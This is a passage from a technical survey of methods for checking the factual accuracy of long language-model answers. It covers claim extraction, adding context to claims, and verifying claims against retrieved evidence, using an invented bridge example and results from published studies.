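Converting claims into questions does not work well as a replacement for comparing answers. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, methods that measured only whether the replies to these questions agreed had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.65. One problem is that many claims do not convert into a question with a single right answer. Katherine Ryan is an actor, a comedian and a writer, so different replies to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" can all be correct. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem, but the question contains the answer.

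### Choosing which claims to check first

Scores with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 are useful for ranking claims, but they aren't accurate enough to be used alone to decide which claims are true. Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, the 50 kept would include about 5 errors, and the 50 removed would include about 23 errors and 27 correct claims.

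Filtering by the score therefore removes more correct claims than incorrect ones. The score is more useful for directing a fact-checker, since checking half of the claims would find about 23 of the 28 errors. Filtering also makes the remaining text look more reliable without showing the reader what is missing. For this reason, Bouchard and colleagues' software reports the scores and the removed claims.

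Qin and colleagues divided the work this way by giving their detector two thresholds. The detector accepts claims that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and passes the rest to an outside tool such as a search engine. Balanced accuracy for RATE-FT rose from 79.6% to 85.0%, but the 85.0% figure counts every claim passed on as correctly classified, so it assumes the tool makes no mistakes.

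The thresholds have to come from labelled examples of the same kind of text. Most of the scores that Bouchard and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of being correct. A system that looks up only the doubtful claims will never look up an error that the model makes consistently. Checking a random sample of the confident claims as well would at least show how many such errors get through.

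## Extracting claims and keeping their context

Scoring or checking the claims in an answer requires a list of them. Claim extraction produces this list by rewriting the answer, usually with a language model. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, because the later steps skip any claim left off the list and check altered claims instead of what the model wrote.

### Splitting sentences into atomic facts

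Most current extractors build on a method from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measured the accuracy of machine-written biographies. *FActScore* judged "atomic facts", defined as short sentences that each convey one piece of information, rather than whole sentences, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Calling such a sentence "partly supported" is subjective, and calling it wrong ignores the parts that are right.

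In the extraction step, a program splits the biography into sentences, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, breaks each sentence into facts. The average ChatGPT biography had about 8 sentences and 35 facts. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances produced eight facts, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". Human experts who revised the lists split 18% of the model's facts and merged 34%, so the definition did not make clear where one fact ends and the next begins. The 157 ChatGPT biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled for HalluEntity come from this collection.

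*FActScore* generates atomic facts and validates them, with no step for adding context. A fact that refers to someone only as "she" doesn't identify the person, but the verifier also receives the name of the biography's subject. This approach suits biographies because nearly every sentence is about the same person and few depend on the sentence before. An explanation of why a bridge closed is harder to split into separate facts because its sentences depend more on one another. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version that uses open models, keeps the same two steps.

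Newer extractors do more than split sentences into claims. Claimify, from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), selects sentences that can be checked, resolves ambiguities and then splits the sentences into claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trains a small Llama model to do similar work in a single call per sentence.

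### Selecting sentences that can be checked

Some sentences contain nothing to check. Zhang and colleagues sorted the sentences of their 500 long answers into facts, opinions, instructions and other types, such as rhetorical questions, and extracted claims only from the facts. Of 2,907 sentences, 2,484 stated facts, 258 were opinions and 64 were instructions. The share of factual sentences varies by source, and Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in answers from Microsoft Copilot.

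A sentence can also be partly checkable. An extractor should keep the two numbers in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and leave out "iconic". Claimify uses a language model to drop a sentence, keep it whole, or rewrite it without the unverifiable part.

Extractors differ widely in how selective they are. SAFE, an earlier extractor based on the FActScore prompt, produced claims from nearly every sentence and skipped only 6.5% of those without a factual claim. VeriScore, which is designed to extract only verifiable claims, skipped 98% of the sentences without a factual claim, but also about a third of the sentences with one. Claimify was in between, identifying 94% of the sentences with factual claims and skipping 88% of the others.

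When the goal is to find errors, skipping too much is the more dangerous mistake. An extractor could misclassify "Bridges of this type cannot withstand floods" as an opinion and skip it, and the overgeneralisation in the Harlow answer would then never reach a checker.

### Resolving pronouns and omissions

The next step, decontextualisation, adds the context each sentence or claim needs to make sense alone. In the Harlow answer, "Ruth Adler designed it" becomes "Ruth Adler designed the Harlow Bridge", and "that June" becomes "June 1968".

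Claimify checks for two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity occurs when it is unclear what a word such as "it" refers to. Structural ambiguity occurs when the grammar allows more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in only one. The model resolves an ambiguity only if readers of the question and surrounding text would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear.

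Discarding a sentence is safer than guessing what it means, but the sentence then goes unchecked. The Harlow answer refers to "Bridges of this type" without ever naming the type. An extractor could write "Bridges of the same type as the Harlow Bridge cannot withstand floods", which is clear enough to check, or it could drop the sentence because the type is unknown.

Added context can itself be wrong, so it helps to keep it separate from the original words. Claimify puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter separation for claims that a model extracts from a summary's source documents. The model returns the rewritten claim and an exact quotation in separate fields, and a program then finds the quotation in the document. The same format would work for answers and would avoid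 having to match reworded claims to their original tokens. A separate check would still have to establish that the quotation supports the claim.

Magomere and colleagues add a step that matters for the false "therefore". After resolving references, their model identifies the relations that the sentence depends on, such as cause, time, comparison or attribution. It then splits the sentence, with instructions to preserve those relations. The model's input includes the question and two sentences on each side of the one being split. For "The bridge therefore closed that June", this window includes the flood, so the model can write a claim that connects the flood to the closure. If the flood had come three sentences earlier, the window would have excluded it. Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that working sentence by sentence can miss relations that span several sentences.

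### What "atomic" means

Deciding when to stop splitting is harder. Metropolitansky and Larson start from "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim per state. But the claim about California also contains "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They conclude that atomicity has no clear endpoint and leave it out of their tests.

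*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this vagueness by applying several extraction methods to the same machine-written biographies. In the figures that *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites from this study, the average ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending on the method. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues' own method averaged 42.3, counting only claims that a model judged to follow from the original sentences.

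The worked examples in the prompt seem to affect the number of claims more than the instructions do. The method with 32.9 claims included the instruction to "split the sentence as much as possible", but the FActScore prompt, which had the same examples without this instruction, produced a similar number. The method with 20.2 claims used different examples. The method with 42.3 claims combined a plain instruction with examples that the researchers had split very finely by hand.

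Those examples follow the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact as a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" therefore gives four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues also count events as individuals, so "the flood damage caused the closure" is atomic because it states one relation between two events. Zhang and colleagues, who also follow Russell, add that an atomic claim cannot be split further without losing meaning. Splitting the causal claim into "there was flood damage" and "there was a closure" fails that test because it loses the causal link.

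A grammatical rule can treat two wordings of the same causal claim differently. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes an automatic check that looks for signs, such as adverbial clauses, that a claim contains several facts. The check would flag "The bridge closed because a flood had damaged its pier", since "because" introduces such a clause, but it might accept "The flood damage caused the closure". If the system then split the first sentence at "because", the causal claim would be lost.

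Finer splitting also produces trivial and repeated claims. Across six test settings, Magomere and colleagues counted an average of 22.9 claims per input with the FActScore method, 8.1 with their own method and 1.7 with DyDecomp, which trains a model to decide when to split. In a human evaluation, the FActScore lists covered the original sentences well but almost always contained overlapping claims. Each extra claim adds a search and a verdict, and changes any score based on the share of supported claims.

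Training an extractor only to help a particular verifier can make its claims too broad. Magomere and colleagues first trained their model on about 13,700 examples from a much larger Llama model. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for well-formatted lists, lists that led the verifier to correct verdicts, and claims that passed a quality checklist. When they trained the model without the examples or the checklist, it produced 3.4 to 3.8 claims per answer on a dataset outside its training data, compared with 5.1 before training. Broad claims helped the verifier reach correct verdicts on the training data, but its verdicts on the other dataset became less accurate.

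### Checking the list against the answer

The finished list should contain everything checkable in the answer, add nothing and avoid repetition. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) gives a measure for each requirement. Let $c$ be the original text and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the extracted claims:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c \text{ entails } a_i]$$

$$\text{completeness} = P(\text{supported} \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

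Correctness is the share of claims that follow from the original text. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims together entail that text. To measure repetition, Huang groups claims that overlap in meaning and computes the semantic entropy over the groups, as other methods do for sampled answers. Four separate claims have a semantic entropy of 1.39, which drops to 1.04 if two overlap. An extractor that returned the original text as one claim would score well on correctness and completeness, but its semantic entropy would be 0.

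An extracted claim is correct if it matches what the answer says, including any mistakes. If an answer wrongly says the Harlow Bridge opened in 1931 and the extractor changes the year to 1932, the correct year, the claim will pass a check against the record and the error will be missed.

Semantic entropy, the measure of repetition, can penalize an extractor for keeping a causal claim. Huang puts two claims in the same group if either entails the other. "The Harlow Bridge closed because of flood damage" entails "The Harlow Bridge closed", so a list containing both gets a lower score, as if one only repeated the other. Huang also uses the sum of the three measures as a training reward, so an extractor could improve its semantic entropy score by dropping the causal claim, although its completeness score should fall.

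Metropolitansky and Larson measured coverage in more detail. They had GPT-4o break each sentence into pieces of information, label each piece as verifiable or not, and check whether the claims covered it:

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable information covered | Unverifiable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
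| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

The claims these extractors produce almost always follow from the text, so omission is the larger problem. GPT-4o both extracted the claims and labeled their coverage, and all the answers came from one dataset. However, the researchers agreed with 97% of the coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

### What extractors lose

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the omissions directly. It used SAFE to extract 451 facts from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B to 14 real user prompts. Four annotators then examined every fact and looked for anything SAFE had left out.

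They found that 12.7% of the facts were incomplete, meaning that a reader would need more context to understand them as the answer intended. Liu and colleagues distinguish three main types:

| Type | Share of incomplete facts | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous concept | 38% | "They reduce emissions." | What "they" refers to |
| Missing comparison | 6% | "The Intel i7 4770k is an older processor." | What it is older than |
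| Omitted condition | 51% | "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more." | "If the demand for gold as jewelry were to disappear" |

Omitted conditions include dates, sources and hypothetical situations. For example, a statement about American wealth "as of 2023" is incomplete without the year. Resolving pronouns and names, which many extractors concentrate on, would therefore not fix most of the incomplete facts.

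The annotators also looked for missing facts, which are links between parts of the answer that no extracted fact contains. Liu and colleagues limited these to temporal links, such as one event following another, and contingency links, such as causes, reasons and conditions. On average, an answer had 24.5 extracted facts and 1.24 missing ones. A checker that works from the extracted list cannot catch errors in the missing links.

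The rates might be lower with a better extractor. Liu and colleagues ran SAFE's prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than current ones. They also counted a fact as incomplete if two annotators marked it, or if one did so with high confidence, which tends to raise the rates.

VeriFact, their own method, starts with SAFE's list and repairs it:

1. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-32B read each fact in context and flag it if it is incomplete. A flag from any one of them is enough.
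2. A program finds the longest stretch of text that each fact shares with the answer and marks it as covered. The models examine the uncovered stretches for words that signal a temporal or contingency link.
3. For each possible link, a model checks that no fact on the list already contains it.
4. A model rewrites the incomplete facts with the missing context and adds a new fact for each missing link.

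A single model agreed poorly with the human annotators, but the three together flagged 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. Combining their flags also produced more false alarms, which Liu and colleagues consider harmless because a rewritten fact can still be correct. That may be too optimistic, since unnecessary context can make a fact harder to verify.

They compared the extractors on a second set of answers, chosen because they were especially prone to these problems. GPT-4o did the counting:

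| Extractor | Incomplete facts | Missing facts per answer | Human-written facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

VERIFY, an extractor that splits the whole answer at once, lost the fewest links because it produces fewer and longer facts. VeriFact lost more links than VERIFY but covered more of the facts people had written for comparison. GPT-4o might have favoured VeriFact, because it helped with the repairs and counted the remaining problems. But a version that used only the two open models did nearly as well, with 26.3% incomplete facts. Part of the improvement could also come from using newer models for the repairs than for the original extraction.

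When people completed the incomplete facts, 24.9% of those facts got a different verdict. The number of supported facts fell sharply, and the number of contradicted facts rose. A false statement without its conditions can be vague enough for some evidence to support it.

### How much context to add

Gunjal and Durrett's "molecular facts" are meant to add only as much context as a claim needs. In their example, the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships comes from a text about a Swedish footballer. The name alone could match evidence about another Ann Jansson, so adding "the Swedish footballer" makes clear who is meant. Adding her date of birth and club would also identify her, but the claim would then need evidence for those details too.

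They therefore set two criteria. Decontextuality means that the claim has the same meaning alone as in the answer. Minimality means choosing, from a set $\mathcal{M}$ of rewritten claims that all meet the first criterion, the one that the most documents support:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support $m$. To extract a claim, GPT-4 Turbo identifies its main subject, checks its internal knowledge for others with the same name, and picks a distinguishing detail, such as profession or birth year. It then rewrites the claim with that detail, without counting documents.

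Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the page about the right person:

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 words |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 words |
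| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 words |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 words |

All three kinds of context helped, most of all on unsupported claims. Molecular facts were not the most accurate overall, but they added less unnecessary information. In a human review of 25 claims, 52% of the molecular facts were both clear and minimal, compared with 16% of the claims from the simple prompt. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

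Metropolitansky and Larson object that the molecular facts method relies on the model's memory to resolve names, which can introduce errors. The method also assumes that the ambiguity concerns a single entity, but most incomplete facts in the study by Liu and colleagues lacked a condition or a comparison, which molecular facts are not designed to restore.

Adding too much context can make a claim fail because of the added detail. Suppose an extractor rewrote the flood claim as "A flood damaged the Harlow Bridge, which opened in 1931, in April 1968". The flood is real, but the opening year is wrong, so the claim is now false. Gunjal and Durrett tested for this problem by writing evidence that supported the original fact but not the added detail. For example, the evidence might confirm an album's release date but not that it was a compilation. Unnecessary additions made 1.7% of claims fail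 with SAFE's rewriting and 9.6% with the simple prompt. Because the evidence was written to expose the problem, these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable. Fewer would fail with ordinary evidence.

Adding context can also repeat the same fact across several claims. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) compares adding context before and after splitting the text into claims. Adding it after splitting can put the other facts back into each claim. For example, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is a different claim. Adding it before splitting can produce "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" once for every sentence about him. If an extractor added the opening year to every sentence about the Harlow Bridge and then split them, one wrong date could count as several errors.

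Their solution is to keep two versions of each claim. A single prompt produces a list of bare claims and a matching list with context. The verifier receives both versions and the source, but judges only the bare claim and uses the other version for context. For example, one bare claim was "He began his wrestling career", and the version with context named the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera but wrongly gave him another wrestler's legal name. A verifier given only the version with context rejected the claim, while one given both accepted it.

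This method changed 17% of the verdicts compared with judging the claims alone, nearly all from false to true. Completing facts had the opposite effect in the study by Liu and colleagues, probably because different information was missing. A verifier may reject "She has appeared in several television series" because "she" is unidentified, and adding her name fixes this. A missing condition makes a claim too easy to support, and restoring it adds a requirement that the evidence may not meet. A change to "true" is not always a correction, so the size of the shift does not measure how much the verdicts improved.

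*TriQua* (2026) describes a compromise in which a basic fact and its qualifiers form one claim. The basic fact would be that the flood damaged the pier, and "in April 1968" would be a qualifier. This keeps the date with its event, but a checker that gives one verdict per claim can't show which part is wrong.

The trade-off between self-containment and faithfulness is especially clear in causal text. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (2026) tested ways to make descriptions of causes and effects understandable on their own. A method that used the surrounding text raised self-containment from 0.38 to 0.65 but lowered faithfulness to the original from 0.82 to 0.57. Unrestricted rewriting by a language model scored 0.61 for self-containment but only 0.04 for faithfulness.

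Metropolitansky and Larson propose judging whether a claim has enough context by checking whether adding more would change the verdict. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't name the court, but only one court could be meant, so the omission is harmless. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete but leaves out that Smith was talking about electric vehicles. He may oppose regulation in other areas, so this omission could change the verdict. To find such cases, they write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts.

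The verdicts on the shorter and fuller versions differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims across the four extractors tested, including Claimify. In another 7% to 10% of cases, the evidence found for each version supported it, but the evidence for the shorter claim did not support the fuller one. For example, a page about a building architect named Miller could seem to support a claim about a political adviser who was "the architect" of a policy. Some of the differences may come from the search or from the extra detail in the fuller version, so missing context is probably to blame less often than these percentages suggest.

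### Extracting the Harlow Bridge answer twice

An extractor that resolves pronouns but ignores linking words would produce the first list below. One that also preserves relations would produce the second:

| Original sentence | Claims without the link | Claims with the link |
|---|---|---|
| The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931. | The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931. | The same |
| Ruth Adler designed it. | Ruth Adler designed the Harlow Bridge. | The same |
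| In April 1968 a flood damaged its east pier. | A flood damaged the east pier of the Harlow Bridge in April 1968. | The same |
| The bridge therefore closed that June. | The Harlow Bridge closed in June 1968. | The Harlow Bridge closed in June 1968. The flood damage to its east pier caused the closure. |
| Bridges of this type cannot withstand floods. | Bridges of the same type as the Harlow Bridge cannot withstand floods. | The same |

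Every claim in the first list follows from the answer, makes sense alone and appears only once, but the list omits the false "therefore". Even a perfect verifier would accept both the flood and the closure without checking whether one caused the other. VeriFact's repair step could recover the link. The program would leave the word "therefore" uncovered because no claim contains it, and the models could then recognise it as causal and add the missing claim.

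The second list keeps the closure as a separate claim even though the causal claim implies it. If the list had only the causal claim, a reader who saw it marked "unsupported" couldn't tell whether the bridge had closed at all. With both claims, the reader can see that the closure is real and the stated reason is wrong.

The causal link also needs to be a claim of its own if the verifier receives each claim in two versions, one bare and one with context. Suppose the bare claim were "The bridge closed" and the version with context were "The Harlow Bridge closed in June 1968 because a flood had damaged its pier", but the flood damage did not cause the closure. The verifier would check only the closure, treat the false cause as background and accept the claim. If the bare claim were "The flood damage caused the closure", the verifier would have to check the cause.

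The flood is the answer's only evidence for its last sentence, but neither list preserves that connection. The answer doesn't mark this step with a word such as "therefore", so a search for linking words that no extracted claim covers would miss it.

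## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Given a list of claims, a checker can compare each one with evidence from outside the model. If it finds a document with the right facts, it can catch errors that confidence scores miss because the model repeats them in every sample.

To check a claim, a language model writes search queries for it, a search engine retrieves documents, and the system selects passages from them. A verifier, usually another language model, then compares the passages with the claim and labels the claim supported, contradicted or undecided.

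A poor result at one step limits every later step. For the claim that flood damage closed the Harlow Bridge, the query "Harlow Bridge flood damage 1968" would mostly find pages about the flood. "Why did the Harlow Bridge close?" is a better query because it doesn't assume the flood was the cause, so it could also find pages about the tunnel. Even then, if the selected passage ended before the sentence about the tunnel, the verifier would have only a flood in April and a closure in June, with no other explanation for the closure.

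### From search to verdict

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024, and researchers still use it as a baseline. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its steps in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. After splitting an answer into atomic facts, SAFE rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone and checks whether it is relevant to the question. It then writes and runs a Google query, five times by default, and judges whether the results support the fact. It reads only snippets, the few lines of text shown under each search result's link.

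*Confirmation bias* (2025) adapts SAFE to check answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It lists three labels, supported, irrelevant and unsupported, so a contradicted fact gets the same label as an undecided one. The relevance check can also discard facts that need checking, a criticism that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeats. Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined, so they left this check out of their system, BAFE.

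BAFE first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, it runs one Google search. On 786 facts from machine-written biographies, its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for *FActScore*, which relies on a single Wikipedia page. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and its snippets often lacked context. Wikipedia is a good source for biographies, so BAFE's advantage may be smaller on other subjects.

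A checker can also decide when to search. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) starts with no evidence, and its verifier either gives a verdict or writes another search query, up to a fixed limit. It performed about as well as SAFE with far fewer searches, and forcing it to search at least once did not improve its verdicts. Removing search entirely lowered GPT-4o's F1 on false claims from 0.68 to 0.57 on one set of questions but raised it from 0.68 to 0.71 on another, where the model had probably already learned most of the facts. Like any checker that looks up only doubtful claims, FIRE can miss errors when its verifier is confident but wrong.

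*VERISCORE* (2024) counts a claim as supported if the evidence supports every part of it, and contradicted if the evidence contradicts at least one part. A claim is inconclusive if the evidence doesn't settle some part, or if different results support and contradict the same part. As worded, the last two definitions overlap. If one page gives 1931 as the year the Harlow Bridge opened and another gives 1932, the claim that it opened in 1931 meets both definitions, so a checker needs a rule for conflicting sources.

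The evidence directly contradicted very few claims in *VERISCORE*'s human study, so the paper's later experiments merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. This simplifies scoring, but readers can't tell from the label whether to correct a claim, such as a year, or search for better evidence.

### Reading whole documents

Snippets work best for claims that some web page states in a sentence or two. Research reports contain many claims that no page states so directly. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker for such reports, called DeepFact-Eval, which works as follows:

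1. It reads the whole report to understand the claim in context.
2. It writes varied queries to cover the relevant documents broadly.
3. It retrieves the documents through Google, and a language model summarises each one.
4. It asks each document follow-up questions about details that matter to the claim but are missing from the summary.
5. If the evidence is still too thin and the budget allows, it writes new queries and repeats the process. Otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

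A summary of a local history might mention only that the bridge closed in 1968. Asking a follow-up question about why it closed could then retrieve the passage about the tunnel from the full text.

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with older checkers and with GPTResearcher, an open-source research agent that they repurposed as a checker. All systems below used GPT-4.1. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts.

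| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPTResearcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 5 | 77.9% | 78.5% | 88.2% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 10 | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |

DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE and 14.3 points more accurate than GPTResearcher. SAFE rejected most of the supported claims. About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have been more accurate than SAFE. GPTResearcher accepted almost all of the supported claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported, because it treated a document on the right topic as support.

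A deeper search setting raised GPTResearcher's cost to $0.28 per claim and slightly lowered its accuracy, to 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% with GPT-5 and still reached 72.5% with Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open model, so its advantage probably comes from its detailed questions.

The size of DeepFact-Eval's advantage is less certain, because experts revised the benchmark's labels partly by auditing its verdicts, which may have biased the labels in its favour. On two datasets that other researchers had labelled, it agreed with 84.6% and 82.0% of the labels.

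The cheaper variant checks related claims together, so they share context and evidence. Checking claims in groups of ten cost less than a fifth as much per claim and lowered accuracy by about seven points. It was still more accurate than GPTResearcher at a similar price.

### Whether to split claims first

DeepFact-Eval checks whole sentences, while SAFE splits them into atomic facts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed evidence on which approach is better. None of the work it covers offers a rule guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

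The best argument for splitting, from Magomere and colleagues, is that a search is less likely to find contradicting evidence if the query combines several statements. A query for "Ruth Adler designed the Harlow Bridge, which opened in 1931" could return many pages about the bridge but none that names the designer.

Splitting claims can also make checking them against evidence less accurate. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, gave the verifier MiniCheck-7B the evidence for each claim and tested it with and without splitting. Its average score over five test sets was 73.3 on whole claims and 65.7 on split ones. The loss grew with the number of facts the verifier had to connect, from 4 points on claims that needed two steps of reasoning to 14 points on claims that needed four. After splitting, the system accepted a claim only if the verifier accepted every part, so one badly written part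 could make it reject a true claim.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether the problem lies in how evidence is matched to the parts. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, along with news articles published within two days of each event, and split the rumours into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether the whole rumours were true or false, with unverified rumours left out. F1 here is the average of the scores for true and false rumours:

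| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting clearly helped only when each part came with both its own evidence and its correct label. Matching evidence without the labels gave a lower score than not splitting. A real checker would not have the correct labels, which reveal much of the answer. When Qwen predicted the labels itself, F1 was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. The 0.596 is higher than the score without splitting, but by less than its standard deviation between runs (0.036).

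Splitting claims into parts lowered the F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on a large fact-checking dataset that doesn't mark the evidence for each part. It made no significant difference on a set of claims about COVID-19.

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, attribute much of the harm from splitting claims to rigid ways of splitting them. They had small language models divide each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and find a verbatim passage for every part that applied. On FEVER, a dataset of short claims that a single passage can usually settle, this lowered Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1% and Qwen3-4B's from 88.2% to 64.6%. The parts lost the context that the full claim gave them.

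Comparing the extracted passages with the full claim before the final verdict raised accuracy again, to 78.7% and 84.5%. Dey and Collomosse tested three models on four datasets, and this step recovered 53% of the accuracy lost in the ten model-dataset combinations where rigid splitting had lowered it. Splitting into atomic claims, which leaves short claims almost intact, lowered accuracy much less. On FEVER, accuracy with atomic claims was 93.3% for Gemma and 87.2% for Qwen.

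Averaged over the four datasets, atomic splitting raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.4% to 77.0% and lowered that of Qwen, the weaker model, from 71.9% to 70.9%. A weak verifier might be expected to gain the most from splitting, because short claims are easier to judge, but if it also does the splitting, bad splits may cancel that gain. Two small models are too few to settle whether weaker verifiers benefit more.

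The best size for a claim also depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that one 7-billion-parameter Llama verifier was most confident when claims contained two facts rather than one. In their tests, the verifiers' confidence correlated with accuracy (0.88). The researchers trained the DyDecomp extractor to keep splitting a claim only when this made the verifier more confident, and accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points over existing ways of splitting.

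In most of these experiments the verifier received its evidence in advance, so the best argument for splitting claims, that it improves the search for evidence, remains largely untested. A sensible compromise is to split claims when writing search queries and then compare the retrieved passages with the whole claim.

### Missing, partial and scattered evidence

Xie and colleagues examined 135 wrong verdicts by FIRE. In 30 cases, the web evidence was missing, incomplete or inaccurate, and in 16 the verifier relied on false facts from its own memory. Faulty or overly literal reasoning caused 26 errors. Another 44 came from problems with the test set, such as wrong labels and claims too vague to judge.

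Huang and colleagues found that checkers that read snippets often default to "unsupported" when retrieval fails, which helps explain why SAFE rejected so many supported claims. An empty search is good evidence against a claim only if the search would have found something had the claim been true. The foreman who repaired the Harlow Bridge may not be named on any web page, but a flood that destroyed a town would be mentioned on many. If the checker returned "undecided" and listed its queries, a reader could judge which case applies.

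Partial support is harder to notice because the passage looks relevant. A newspaper report from April 1968 might confirm the flood and the damaged pier but not that the damage closed the bridge. *VERISCORE* requires the evidence to support every part of a claim, so a checker following that rule would not accept the causal claim. To simplify their test sets, however, Xie and colleagues counted "partially supported" claims in two of them as true, which penalises a strict verifier.

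A checker can also reach the right verdict but cite evidence that doesn't support it. Dey and Collomosse used an automatic test to measure how often the passage cited for a "supported" verdict entailed the full claim. On a dataset with several retrieved documents per claim, Llama3.1-8B gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited a passage that passed the test. The true share may be higher because the test is cautious. It passed only 79% of correct verdicts on claims with evidence chosen by people.

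Verifiers can also be too strict. In one of the FIRE errors, the verifier rejected a claim about "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the evidence called the game "Word-Cross Puzzle". Arithmetic claims allow a more exact comparison. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

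Some true claims aren't fully supported by any single document. Suppose an obituary gives Tomas Reid's year of birth and the archive record gives the year the bridge opened. The claim that Reid was 40 when it opened could follow from the two together, but a verifier that compares the claim with one document at a time would reject it. Zhao and colleagues give a simpler example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. His Wikipedia page doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so *FActScore* marks a true statement about the director as unsupported, although the film's page confirms it.

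Combining documents creates the opposite risk. One page might report that a flood damaged the Harlow Bridge, and another that flood damage closed a different bridge that June. Together the pages cover every part of the false causal claim, but they describe separate events. Dey and Collomosse call this patchwork aggregation. To catch it, they added a check that measures how strongly each three-sentence passage supports or contradicts the full claim, and can overturn the verdict. The check raised the share of "supported" verdicts with adequate evidence in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Errors about the wrong person or the wrong action mostly remained, because the check cannot recover a passage that earlier steps did not select.

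### Sources that are wrong
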